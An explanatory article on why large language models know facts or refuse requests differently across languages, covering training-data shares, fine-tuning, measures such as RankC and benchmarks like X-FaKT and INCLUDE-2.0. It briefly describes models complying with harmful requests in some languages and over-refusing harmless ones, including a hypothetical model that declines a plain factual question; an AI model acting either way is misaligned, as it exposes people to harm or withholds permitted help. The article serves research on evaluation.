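# Cross-lingual gaps in factual knowledge and refusal in large language models

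## What it means for a model to know a fact in one language and not in another

Most current large language models work in dozens of languages, but not equally well. The same model can answer a factual question correctly in one language and wrongly in another, or refuse a harmful request in one language and comply with it in another. For example, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked language models which country Rashed Al Shashai is from. Several correctly answered "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

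The example comes from a set of about 800 questions on topics such as cities, artists, politicians and festivals. Aggarwal and colleagues asked 14 models with publicly available weights each question in 13 languages. Every model made more mistakes, on average, when the question was not in the language associated with the country in the answer. The researchers conclude that models often store facts separately for each language. That is a possible explanation, but several quite different states of the model could produce a wrong answer in English, and telling them apart takes some background on how models acquire facts and how developers then train them to behave.

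### Training text and resource tiers

A model acquires its facts in pretraining, when developers adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts a very large body of text. Its parametric knowledge is what it can later state from the weights alone. Researchers usually test this with closed-book question answering, in which the model answers short factual questions without outside help, such as a search engine or documents, and a grader, now often another language model, compares each reply with a reference answer.

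The mix of languages in the training text therefore matters a good deal, but outsiders rarely know it. OpenAI keeps the data behind its GPT models confidential, as *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023) notes, so researchers use Common Crawl's published archive of web pages as a proxy. Google built the training set for its T5 models from that archive, and the Falcon models drew on it too. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

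In *ChatGPT Beyond English*, Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) listed 37 languages' shares of the archive. English had 45.9%, Arabic 0.67% and Swahili 0.0077%, so there was roughly 6,000 times as much English as Swahili. A language's number of speakers is a poor predictor of its share. Dutch, with 30 million speakers, had more than 250 times as much text as Swahili, with 71 million. The shares have not changed much since. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl and Arabic of 0.65%. They warn that these figures count pages and do not directly measure the quantity of words.

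Researchers use these shares to sort languages into resource tiers. Lai and colleagues call a language high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, low-resource between 0.01% and 0.1%, and extremely low-resource below that. Later studies often merge the bottom two tiers, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does, and call any language below 0.1% low-resource. Other studies use different criteria or give none, so a language's tier varies from paper to paper.

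| Language | Share of Common Crawl, 2023 | Lai and colleagues | Aggarwal and colleagues | *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.88% | high | high | not listed |
| Turkish | 0.84% | medium | low | not listed |
| Arabic | 0.67% | medium | medium | medium |
| Thai | 0.41% | medium | low | medium |
| Bengali | 0.093% | low | not listed | medium |
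| Swahili | 0.0077% | extremely low | low | low |

Arabic's tier is less settled than the table suggests. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, places it in the top tier because the leading AI companies invest in it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) places Swahili in the middle tier because it has more curated datasets than languages such as Hausa. Results for "low-resource languages" are hard to compare across studies without knowing which languages each study included.

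The quality and variety of training text matter as well as the amount. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in smaller languages is more often nonsensical or labeled as the wrong language, and the clean text that remains comes largely from a few sources such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. A model could learn decent Swahili grammar from such text but very few facts about living people.

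### Safety training and refusal

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, and it can continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this by fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on selected examples. Lai and colleagues describe how ChatGPT was fine-tuned. First, people write example replies to sample requests, and the model trains on them. People then rank several of the model's own replies from better to worse, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

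Safety training applies these methods to harmful requests. The demonstrations include refusals, refusals are ranked higher, and the model learns to refuse requests that resemble the ones in training. It may still comply with a harmful request or decline a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. The refusal gap is the difference between languages in how often a model declines the same harmful requests.

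Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, and most of it also originates in English. Onuoha and colleagues audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 21 safety resources and found that some material described as written by native speakers had been machine-translated from English. For self-harm and sexual content, they found nothing natively written in Hausa or Swahili. Even a language with plenty of web text can be short of fine-tuning data. Mortazavi and colleagues count one Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) but still list preference data, the human rankings just described, among the resources that are scarce in Persian. A resource tier based on web pages is therefore a better guide to what a model may have read in a language than to how its developers trained it to behave in that language.

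### Four reasons for a missing answer

A model may fail to give a fact in some language because it never learned the fact, which depends mostly on how often the fact occurs in the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in each language studied, a model was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in its pretraining text. In Russian, recall was close to perfect for facts that occurred more than a thousand times. Models are less likely to learn facts recorded mainly in local-language sources, because English text, however abundant, may hardly mention them.

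The phrase "never learned" is ambiguous because a model has one set of weights for all its languages. If a model read about Al Shashai only in Arabic and can answer only in Arabic, one could say that it never learned the fact in English, or that it learned the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked in English. The second description is more useful because it requires evaluators to try other ways of asking before they conclude that the model lacks the fact. Under this description, a model has learned a fact if at least one way of asking elicits it.

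Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, turned that idea into a measurement. They had 13 models respond eight times to each of their questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A question's grade is c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. To test whether a model had stored, or "encoded", a fact, they gave it the source passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing piece, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed at the end. The model encodes the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. It knows the fact only if its grade exceeds 0.5 on each of four ordinary questions asked without the passage. Two of these follow the direction of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig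 at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking, the researchers' term for written-out reasoning before the answer. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited ones, but the gap in recall was larger. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-visited pages and 84.6% from the most-visited ones.

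Even the strongest models of early 2026 can learn a fact and fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether a change of language is enough to cause this. Changing the phrasing of a question made no significant difference in any of their 104 comparisons, but reversing its direction did. Translation changes more than paraphrasing does, including the spelling of names, which can lead to errors. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked in English, Llama-3-70B correctly placed the city of Dijon in France. In Hindi, which writes the name in another script, the model took it for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

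A model can also reach the fact but fail to express it in the language of the question. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a model's intermediate computations into words to show which answer is leading at each stage. In 21.7% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, the right answer formed in English partway through, but the model failed to produce it in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the right answer never became the leading answer in English, which could mean that the model had not learned the fact or that it had not reached it. All the languages tested have far more text than Swahili, so the proportions may well differ for low-resource languages.

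Finally, the model may withhold the answer. Safety training can teach it to refuse questions about a topic, or questions that superficially resemble them, while the fact stays in its weights.

A question about Al Shashai's country can illustrate all four. Suppose four hypothetical models are asked it in Swahili. Model A was never trained on text containing his name and guesses Egypt. Model B was trained on Arabic text about him and would answer correctly in Arabic, but it fails to retrieve the fact when asked in Swahili and also guesses Egypt. Model C arrives at "Saudi Arabia" internally, in English, but then outputs the Swahili name of a different country. Model D replies that it cannot share personal details about individuals. The reference answer is Saudi Arabia, so all four models score zero. More training text about Saudi Arabia would help model A, whereas model C needs to convert its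 internal answer into Swahili correctly and model D needs different safety training. A developer could not tell from the scores which of these fixes a model needs.

Model D's score of zero depends on how refusals are marked. Ordinary accuracy counts a refusal as a failure. The grade that Calderon and colleagues use leaves out unattempted answers, so a model that declined seven times out of eight and answered correctly once would get a perfect 1. This hardly matters in their data, because fewer than 5% of responses were neither correct nor incorrect. On subjects where models often refuse, the choice of rule could determine the result.

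### Default score and latent knowledge

A benchmark accuracy figure is a default score, the share of questions a model answers correctly under one fixed setup, with one wording, one answer format, one language, and thinking either on or off. Latent knowledge is what the model knows but does not show under that setup. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out that knowledge through prompting, repeated sampling or further training.

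The gap between what a model knows internally and what it expresses can be large. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 closed-book questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge as the proportion of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored the answers first with the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, and then with a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. Measured knowledge was higher with the classifier in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

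Picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, so this is a lenient test of knowledge. The questions also covered only four kinds of fact (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors). Other ways of asking recover facts in a form that users would see. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had encoded but did not know directly.

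The language of the question is another elicitation setting. The same model can miss a question about Al Shashai in English and answer it correctly in Arabic. English is often the stronger choice. Lai and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT could do better with English instructions even when the task and text were in another language. For a Saudi fact, Arabic may be better. No language is neutral, so evaluators who test in English are making a choice about elicitation, even if they don't think of it as one.

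Crediting a model with a fact if it answers correctly in any of many languages, just as one successful task is enough to show that a fact is encoded, risks mistaking lucky guesses for knowledge. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model that had seen no Persian in training still chose the right option in 26.0% of Persian questions, where chance would give 20%. A model that knows nothing and guesses independently in 13 languages, with a 20% chance in each, would choose the right option at least once about 94.5% of the time. Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended questions but still possible. For example, a model asked in Arabic about a man with an Arabic name may say "Saudi Arabia" because it is a likely answer. Even a correct answer in Arabic is therefore weaker evidence of a stored fact than it first appears, and an evaluator would want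 to see the same model answer correctly about Egyptians and Jordanians too.

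## How studies measure whether a fact survives a change of language

In a cross-lingual test, researchers ask one model the same questions in several languages and compare the answers. A wrong answer means different things depending on where the fact is documented. If many Swahili web pages mention a fact and the model gets it wrong in Swahili, it failed on something it could have learned in that language. If only Hebrew pages mention the fact, the model has to use what it learned in Hebrew to answer in Swahili. Researchers use the term "knowledge transfer" for answering a question in one language when the answer is documented mainly in another.

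### Which facts the test sets contain

The oldest test sets are fill-in-the-blank exercises. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa), and a template turns it into "The capital of Canada is ___". Researchers check whether the model gives the correct answer the highest probability among a list of candidates, rather than having it write an answer. *X-FACTR* (2020) extended this method to 23 languages and to answers longer than one token, and *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) extended it to 53 languages with the mLAMA dataset.

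Both sets have different numbers of questions in different languages, so a lower score in Thai than in English could partly reflect differences in the facts tested. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided this by keeping only the questions that exist in every language. Their dataset, BMLAMA, has 6,792 questions in its 17-language version but only 3,070 in its 53-language version. They also warn that any set of "universal" facts will favour the regions that fact databases such as Wikidata, which is linked to Wikipedia, cover best.

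*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of BMLAMA. Many BMLAMA sentences have the missing word in the middle, which does not suit current models because they write from left to right. Many of its relations also have several right answers. For example, a country usually borders more than one other, and a model that names a neighbour missing from the answer key is marked wrong. The resulting dataset, KLAR, has 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Each fact is presented as a question followed by "The answer is:", and each of the 20 relations allows only one answer.

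The choice of relations also limits what a score covers. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,500 true-or-false claims, all of which fall under 18 BMLAMA templates in the paper's own breakdown, although the paper describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Of these claims, 1,098 concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages, so the results are mostly about geography.

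*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests facts documented mainly in one language, whereas all the sets above contain facts that many languages document. It sampled 100 articles from each of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, all with at least 100 views in 2023 and no equivalent in the other 11 editions. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators then discarded questions about general knowledge, such as science, and kept those tied to the language's own speakers. One example asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German (Tobias Meister). The final set has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. Most are about region-embedded facts, which local-language sources record but others rarely do.

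ECLeKTic uses Wikipedia as a proxy for a model's training data. Goldman and colleagues assume that the information in an article appears many times in the training data in the article's own language, and seldom or never in the others. This assumption becomes less reliable over time, because the articles come from a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include later translations of them, or the test itself.

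CLIKE, the dataset behind *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024), contains Wikidata facts in 13 languages. According to Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Wikipedia covers every fact in all 13. A wrong answer therefore suggests that the model failed to recall something it probably read in the language of the question. However, the questions in their study are unevenly spread across languages. They used 2,000 entities, which would give 26,000 questions if each appeared in every language, but they report about 18,000. Their standard errors imply roughly 1,800 questions in English and only about 190 in Hindi, so differences between languages in their results partly reflect differences in which facts were tested.

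| Test set | Languages | Number of facts | Where the facts are documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-FACTR | 23 | differs by language | widely, with gaps |
| mLAMA | 53 | differs by language | widely, with gaps |
| BMLAMA | 17 or 53 | 6,792 or 3,070 | in every language tested |
| KLAR | 17 | 2,619 | in every language tested, one right answer each |
| ECLeKTic | 12 | 384 | in one of the 12 Wikipedias |
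| CLIKE | 13 | 2,000 entities in the subset used by Diskind and colleagues | in all 13 Wikipedias |

### Accuracy, overlap and direction

Suppose a researcher asks a model about 1,000 facts in English and in Swahili. It answers 500 correctly in both languages (B), 200 only in English (E) and 50 only in Swahili (S). It misses the other 250 in both. Researchers can calculate all the common measures from these four counts.

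| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | (B + E) / 1,000 | 70% |
| Accuracy in Swahili | (B + S) / 1,000 | 55% |
| Accuracy gap | (E − S) / 1,000 | 15 points |
| Overlap of correct answers | B / (B + E + S) | 67% |
| Directional consistency from English | B / (B + E) | 71% |
| Directional consistency from Swahili | B / (B + S) | 91% |
| Union | (B + E + S) / 1,000 | 75%, or 5 points above English |

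The accuracy gap is a net figure. The model gets 200 facts right only in English and 50 right only in Swahili, so the gap is 150 facts even though 250 differ between the languages. A model with 250 facts correct only in English and another 250 correct only in Swahili would have no gap, although users would get quite different knowledge from it in each language.

Overlap captures that mismatch. It is the number of facts the model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one, and Qi and colleagues trace it to X-FACTR. Overlap doesn't show which language the model does better in. It would still be 67% if the 250 mismatched facts split evenly, 125 to each language. It also leaves out the 250 facts the model missed in both languages, so it doesn't show whether the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

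Directional consistency, which Ahmad and colleagues use, is the share of facts a model gets right in English that it also gets right in another language. In the example, the model fails in Swahili on 200 of the 700 facts it gets right in English, but fails in English on only 50 of the 550 it gets right in Swahili. A study that starts only from the facts right in English does not count those 50.

Overlap and directional consistency both depend on accuracy. The model answers only 550 questions correctly in Swahili, so at most 550 of its 700 English facts could survive, which caps directional consistency from English at 79%. The observed figure is 71%. Because the model is less accurate in Swahili, 150 of the 200 lost facts would be lost even if it knew in English every fact it knows in Swahili. Directional consistency also does not reflect how many facts a model knows. A model with seven correct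 answers in English, five of which survived, would score the same 71%.

The union counts every fact the model gets right in at least one language. It assumes that someone can tell which of two conflicting answers to trust. It also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, so Diskind and colleagues caution that such totals may be too high.

### RankC

Cross-lingual consistency is how far a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Qi and colleagues argue that matching wrong answers should count towards it. For example, BLOOM-3b gives the same wrong answer to one question in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, which suggests to them that these languages share something inside the model. Their measure, RankC, compares whole rankings of candidate answers instead of only the top choice.

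For each question, the model ranks the same N candidates once in each language. P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for the question is a weighted sum:

consistency = w₁ · P@1 + w₂ · P@2 + … + w_N · P@N, where w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

RankC is the average of this score over all questions. The weights fall steeply, so the top of the list matters most. With three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

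A model might rank Apple, Google and Nintendo as candidates for the blank in "Steve Jobs worked for ___". If the English ranking is Apple, Google, Nintendo and the Swahili ranking is Google, Apple, Nintendo, the top choices differ (P@1 = 0), but the top two contain the same names (P@2 = 1), as do the top three (P@3 = 1). P@2 has a weight of 0.245 and P@3 a weight of 0.090, so the score is 0.335. If the two rankings are identical and both put Google first, the score is 1, although both answers are wrong.

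Studies therefore need to report accuracy alongside RankC, since a model that gives the same wrong answers in every language can have a very high RankC. This is why Ahmad and colleagues prefer a directional measure. Two random rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on RankC on average, because random lists overlap by chance. For example, two random top-five lists drawn from the same ten names share half their names on average. BLOOM-3b's average of 25% across language pairs is thus closer to chance than it looks.

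RankC is also hard to use with closed models, because it requires the model's probability for every candidate answer, which their developers rarely make available. Wang and colleagues reject it because it relies on the model's next token. When asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, BLOOM-560M answered "South America". The right answer is Antarctica, but the two names begin with the same token in Chinese, so a grader that checked only that token would have marked the answer correct. Wang and colleagues instead grade the full answer and report overlap.

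### Knowledge transfer

ECLeKTic needs measures of its own because every question has a source language, the one whose Wikipedia contains the fact. Goldman and colleagues define two. Overall success is the share of questions that the model answers correctly both in the source language and in the language it is being tested in. The transfer score counts only the questions that the model got right in the source language, and gives the share of those that it also got right in the tested language. The two are linked by in-language accuracy, which is accuracy when a question is asked in the language it was written in:

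overall success = in-language accuracy × transfer score

If the 1,000 facts in the example all came from Swahili sources, in-language accuracy would be 55%, the transfer score into English would be 91%, and overall success would be 50%.

A weak model can get a high transfer score if it carries over the few facts it knows. In Goldman and colleagues' results, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, had a transfer score of 40.3% but an overall success rate of only 8.7%, which implies that it answered about 22% of questions correctly in their source languages. The reported averages also appear to include the source-language version of each question, which always counts as a successful transfer. If so, one case in twelve is an automatic success, and the 17.2% transfer score of Olmo 2 7B, the weakest model in the study, would correspond to a true transfer rate of roughly 10% into other languages.

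Diskind and colleagues use "knowledge transfer" more simply, to mean accuracy on all ECLeKTic questions asked in a language other than the source, whether or not the model could answer them in the source language. For the Swahili facts above, their figure for English would be 70%, because it includes the 200 facts that the model answered only in English. The two papers' "transfer" figures are therefore not comparable, even though the questions are the same.

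### Consistent answers and shared storage

None of these measures shows that a model stores a fact once and uses it in every language. In the 1,000-fact example, if success in English had no connection with success in Swahili, the model would get 0.70 × 0.55 × 1,000 = 385 facts right in both languages, but it got 500. Shared storage could explain the excess, but the model could also find well-known facts easier in every language. A place mentioned often in English pretraining text, such as Paris, tends to be mentioned often in Swahili text too, so a model could learn its location separately in each language.

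*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* tests whether a model that gives the same answer in different languages uses one stored fact or separate copies. The researchers edit a fact inside the model in one language and check whether the answer changes in others, as it should if the languages share that fact. They found that when a lower-resource language was paired with any language in a different script, the answers were often highly consistent but few of the stored facts were shared. Identical answers are therefore weak evidence of a shared fact, particularly for lower-resource languages.

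A more accurate model is automatically more consistent, because two correct answers agree, so a study that claims to have improved consistency needs to separate the two effects. Diskind and colleagues do this by sorting pairs of answers into three groups: both correct, one correct and neither correct. They measure how often the answers agreed within each group in the original model, then apply those rates to the changed model's mix of groups. In one comparison, consistency rose from 49.8% to 74.1%. The gain in accuracy alone would have raised it to 68.1%, so only the remaining 6 points are an improvement in consistency itself.

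### Translation errors and names

Most test sets start in English, so nearly all translation errors lower scores in other languages and exaggerate the lead of English. Some errors are systematic. BMLAMA inserts names into templates without changing their endings, and Ahmad and colleagues note that its Polish sentences therefore use the dictionary form of a country's name where the grammar requires another case. A model that fails on such a sentence may still complete a grammatical version correctly.

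Studies usually rely on speakers of the languages to check the translations. ECLeKTic had one group of annotators review the questions and another review the translations, with English as a pivot language because few people can check Hebrew against Japanese. It dropped questions that depended on the meaning of a particular word as untranslatable. For *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) relied more on automated review. They began with 100,113 candidate facts in 12 languages and released 58,807, marking which language versions of each test question had passed verification.

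Goldman and colleagues also checked for translation errors and several other faults at once by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant Wikipedia text along with the question. Overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. A badly garbled question would have stayed unanswerable even with the text, so faulty questions and grading mistakes together can explain only a small part of the model's failures without it.

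A name can cause trouble even in a good translation, as with Dijon in Hindi. Diskind and colleagues describe a Japanese question about a district named after the building company Preconsa. The model converted the Japanese spelling back into Latin letters as "Prikon" and said it could find no information about such a place. Test builders reduce this problem by taking names from Wikidata or Wikipedia, which list the established form in each language, and by adding a description, as in ECLeKTic's "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". Researchers can test how much the name itself matters by supplying it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised overall success to 41.4%, and adding the article's title in that language raised it to 47.4%.

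Software can corrupt prompts in non-Latin scripts before they reach the model. Ahmad and colleagues found that the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) they had loaded for one model silently discarded all non-Latin characters, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt arrived empty. Without a check, the result would have looked like a severe knowledge gap. They now convert every prompt into tokens and back, and require an exact match before testing a model.

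### Guessing

On multiple-choice questions, guessing makes models appear to know more than they do and narrows the gaps between languages. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example had four options each. A model that knows a share k of the facts and guesses at random on the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4. Scores of 70% in English and 55% in Swahili then correspond to k = 60% and k = 40%, so the 15-point gap in scores reflects a 20-point gap in knowledge.

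Lucky guesses also make the model seem to know some facts only in Swahili. If the model knew in English everything it knows in Swahili, it would guess on 400 questions in English and get 300 of them wrong. It would also have to guess on those 300 in Swahili, and would get about 75 right. In the example, the model answers only 50 questions correctly in Swahili alone, so guessing could account for all of them and for the union's whole 5-point advantage.

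Ahmad and colleagues face the same problem with true-or-false claims, where a model that guessed at every claim outside English would still have a directional consistency of about 50%. Their average of 84% across eight models should be compared with that 50%. Some models also strongly favour one verdict in certain languages, which lowers accuracy for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Their main measure is therefore AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, because it does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false".

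Multiple-choice questions are harder to guess when the wrong options resemble the right one, and von Rad and colleagues match their options by type and length. A second test with open answers is a stronger control, because a model can get better at choosing answers without getting better at recalling facts. One training method that von Rad and colleagues applied to Qwen-2.5-7B raised its multiple-choice accuracy on PolyFact by more than 5 points in both high-resource and low-resource languages. On KLAR, where the model has to produce the answer, the change was between −0.6 and +0.1 points.

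### Answers in the wrong language and weaker graders

When a model answers in its own words, researchers must decide whether to accept "Ottawa" in Latin letters as the answer to a question in Chinese. A grader that looks for the exact Chinese name will mark it wrong. Diskind and colleagues instruct their grader, a language model, to accept a correct answer in any language. The lenient rule is better for measuring what the model knows, while the strict one is better for measuring what a Chinese speaker would get from it. Reporting both scores would show how many failures are only failures to answer in the right language, but studies rarely do so. Ahmad and colleagues avoid the issue by requiring the English words TRUE or FALSE in every language, so their test cannot detect a model that finds the answer but cannot express it in the language of the question.

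Automatic graders tend to be less reliable outside English. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note that developers tune them mainly for English and a few other high-resource languages. They therefore translate the model's answers into English before grading. To measure how much information the translation loses, they translated English answers into another language and back, then scored how much of the information in the two versions matched. The scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. A model that scored 0.80 in Japanese would therefore be 0.06 below the highest score the method can register for that language.

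Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, found a similar ceiling for graders that compare meanings numerically. Their method turns each answer into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are across languages. The correct reference answers scored only 0.849 against one another, so GPT-3.5's score of 0.706 was better than it looks on a scale that ends at 1.

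Language models grade answers better with help. Goldman and colleagues give their grader the relevant Wikipedia passage, translated into the language of the question, so it does not have to rely on its own knowledge of an obscure fact. Human spot checks are the remaining safeguard, but they are often limited. von Rad and colleagues report that the model they used to vet PolyFact's questions agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. Diskind and colleagues checked 100 graded answers by hand and found the grader reliable. They tested 17 languages, so an even spread would give about six answers per language. A grader that was wrong a fifth of the time in one language would have about a one-in-four chance of grading all six correctly.

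## How large the knowledge gap is and which way it runs

Early studies, from 2020 to 2023, showed that a model's factual accuracy depends on the language of the question, but they disagreed about which language works best. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Qi and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate in each language but no more consistent across languages. Results on GeoMLAMA, a 2022 test set, showed that a country's own language was not always the best one for eliciting facts about it. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, found that ChatGPT did better with English instructions. These studies used different models, facts and formats, so their results were hard to reconcile.

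### Facts about a country in that country's language

X-FaKT, the benchmark behind the Al Shashai example, pairs each of its 13 languages with one country, such as Greek with Greece and Swahili with Kenya. The answer to every question is one of those 13 countries. Aggarwal and colleagues compared each model's error rate on questions in the language paired with the answer to its error rate on questions in the other 12 languages.

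Llama-3-70B, the best of the 14 models, got 2.4% of questions wrong in the country's own language and 9.9% wrong in the other languages. Phi-3-4B, the weakest, got 42.5% and 78.0% wrong. The gap was smaller in larger models of the same family. For Gemma-2, it was 35.8 percentage points with 2 billion parameters, 17.3 with 9 billion and 12.2 with 27 billion.

Averaged over all models, the gap was about the same in every resource tier, although error rates were not:

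| Language of the question | Errors on facts about its own country | Errors on facts about other countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 3.8% | 29.8% | 26.0 points |
| Medium-resource | 26.7% | 50.5% | 23.8 points |
| Low-resource | 29.5% | 53.9% | 24.4 points |

Models did better in Swahili and Turkish than expected for languages in the low-resource tier. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the languages' use of the Latin alphabet, in which many names are spelled as they are in English.

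They also combine the two error rates into a single score. With a for the error rate in the country's own language and n for the error rate in the others, both as fractions:

factual recall = 3/2 × (1 / (a + n + 1) − 1/3)

transferability = 2 × (1 / (|a − n| + 1) − 1/2)

The X-FaKT score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either one is low. Llama-3-70B scored 0.848 out of 1. The raw error rates are more informative than the score, which can fall when a model gets more local facts right. Gemma-2-2B made fewer errors than Llama-3.2-3B both in the country's own language (10.0% against 24.1%) and in the other languages (45.8% against 47.5%). The two models still scored almost the same, 0.468 and 0.467, because Gemma's gap between languages was wider.

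Some of the gap may come from guessing rather than knowledge. A model that knew nothing and always named the country paired with the question's language would make no errors in that country's language and would be wrong every time in the others. Real models may guess the same way when they are unsure. X-FaKT also compares a country's language with the average of 12 others, including Nepali and Thai, rather than with English alone, so it doesn't show whether a user should ask about Greece in Greek or in English.

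### INCLUDE-2.0

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in 91 languages, using more than 220,000 four-option questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries. About 78% of the questions had not appeared in an earlier benchmark, and native speakers checked that they had been extracted correctly. GPT-5.5 then translated every question and its options into English, so each model could answer the same question in both languages.

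GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four types, according to how the answer depends on a region:

| Type | How the answer depends on the region | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | It is the same everywhere | mathematics, physical laws |
| Region-conditional | It changes with the country's rules or institutions | speed limits, voting ages |
| Region-anchored | It is a fixed fact about one place, widely documented | major wars, famous politicians |
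| Region-embedded | It is a fixed fact recorded mainly in local sources | folk instruments, minor historical figures |

Telling the last two types apart requires judging whether major English-language reference works cover the fact. Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions and agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 agreed with each of them about 80% of the time on average. The labels are reliable enough for comparing large groups of questions, but many individual labels are debatable.

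Romanou and colleagues tested four commercial frontier models and 20 open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. The prompt named the country the exam came from, let the model reason, and asked for the letter of the answer. The results are averages over languages, so Jju, a Nigerian language with 599 questions, counts as much as Persian with 24,102. The exams differ in subject and difficulty, and the researchers warn against comparing scores between languages or countries. Comparing the original and English versions of the same questions is safer.

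### The reversal between frontier and open-weight models

On region-specific questions (every type except region-agnostic), all four frontier models scored higher in the original language, by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.7, 7.2 for GPT-5.5 and 9.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models scored higher in English. Among those 18, the largest gap was 11.0 points, for Llama 3.1-8B, and two models had gaps of only 0.1 or 0.2 points. The remaining open-weight models, Gemma 3-27B and Gemma 4-31B, scored higher in the original language, by 0.6 and 3.8 points.

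The averages could hide differences between languages, so Romanou and colleagues ran a significance test for each pairing of a model and a language. The test compared the number of questions the model got right only in the original language with the number it got right only in English. For the frontier models, 210 of 355 pairings showed a significant difference, and 208 of those favoured the original language. That advantage is therefore widespread, but about four in ten pairings showed no clear difference. For the open-weight models, 855 of 1,800 pairings showed a significant difference, and 674 of those favoured English.

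Each question has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the model answers it correctly in both languages, only one or the other, or neither. The table shows the share of region-specific questions with each outcome, calculated from Romanou and colleagues' published figures.

| Model | Right in both | Original only | English only | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 17.3% |
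| GPT-5.5 | 65.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.6% | 12.3% | 8.0% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 53.2% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 41.4% | 12.2% | 15.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 40.9% | 12.7% | 15.3% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.9% | 13.0% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

Across all 24 models, the share of questions answered correctly only in the original language varies little, from 11.0% to 16.8%. The share answered correctly only in English ranges from 3.8% to 24.0% and accounts for most of the reversal in the gap's direction. The frontier models fail in the original language on 9–18% of the region-specific questions they answer correctly in English, and fail in English on 19–23% of those they answer correctly in the original language.

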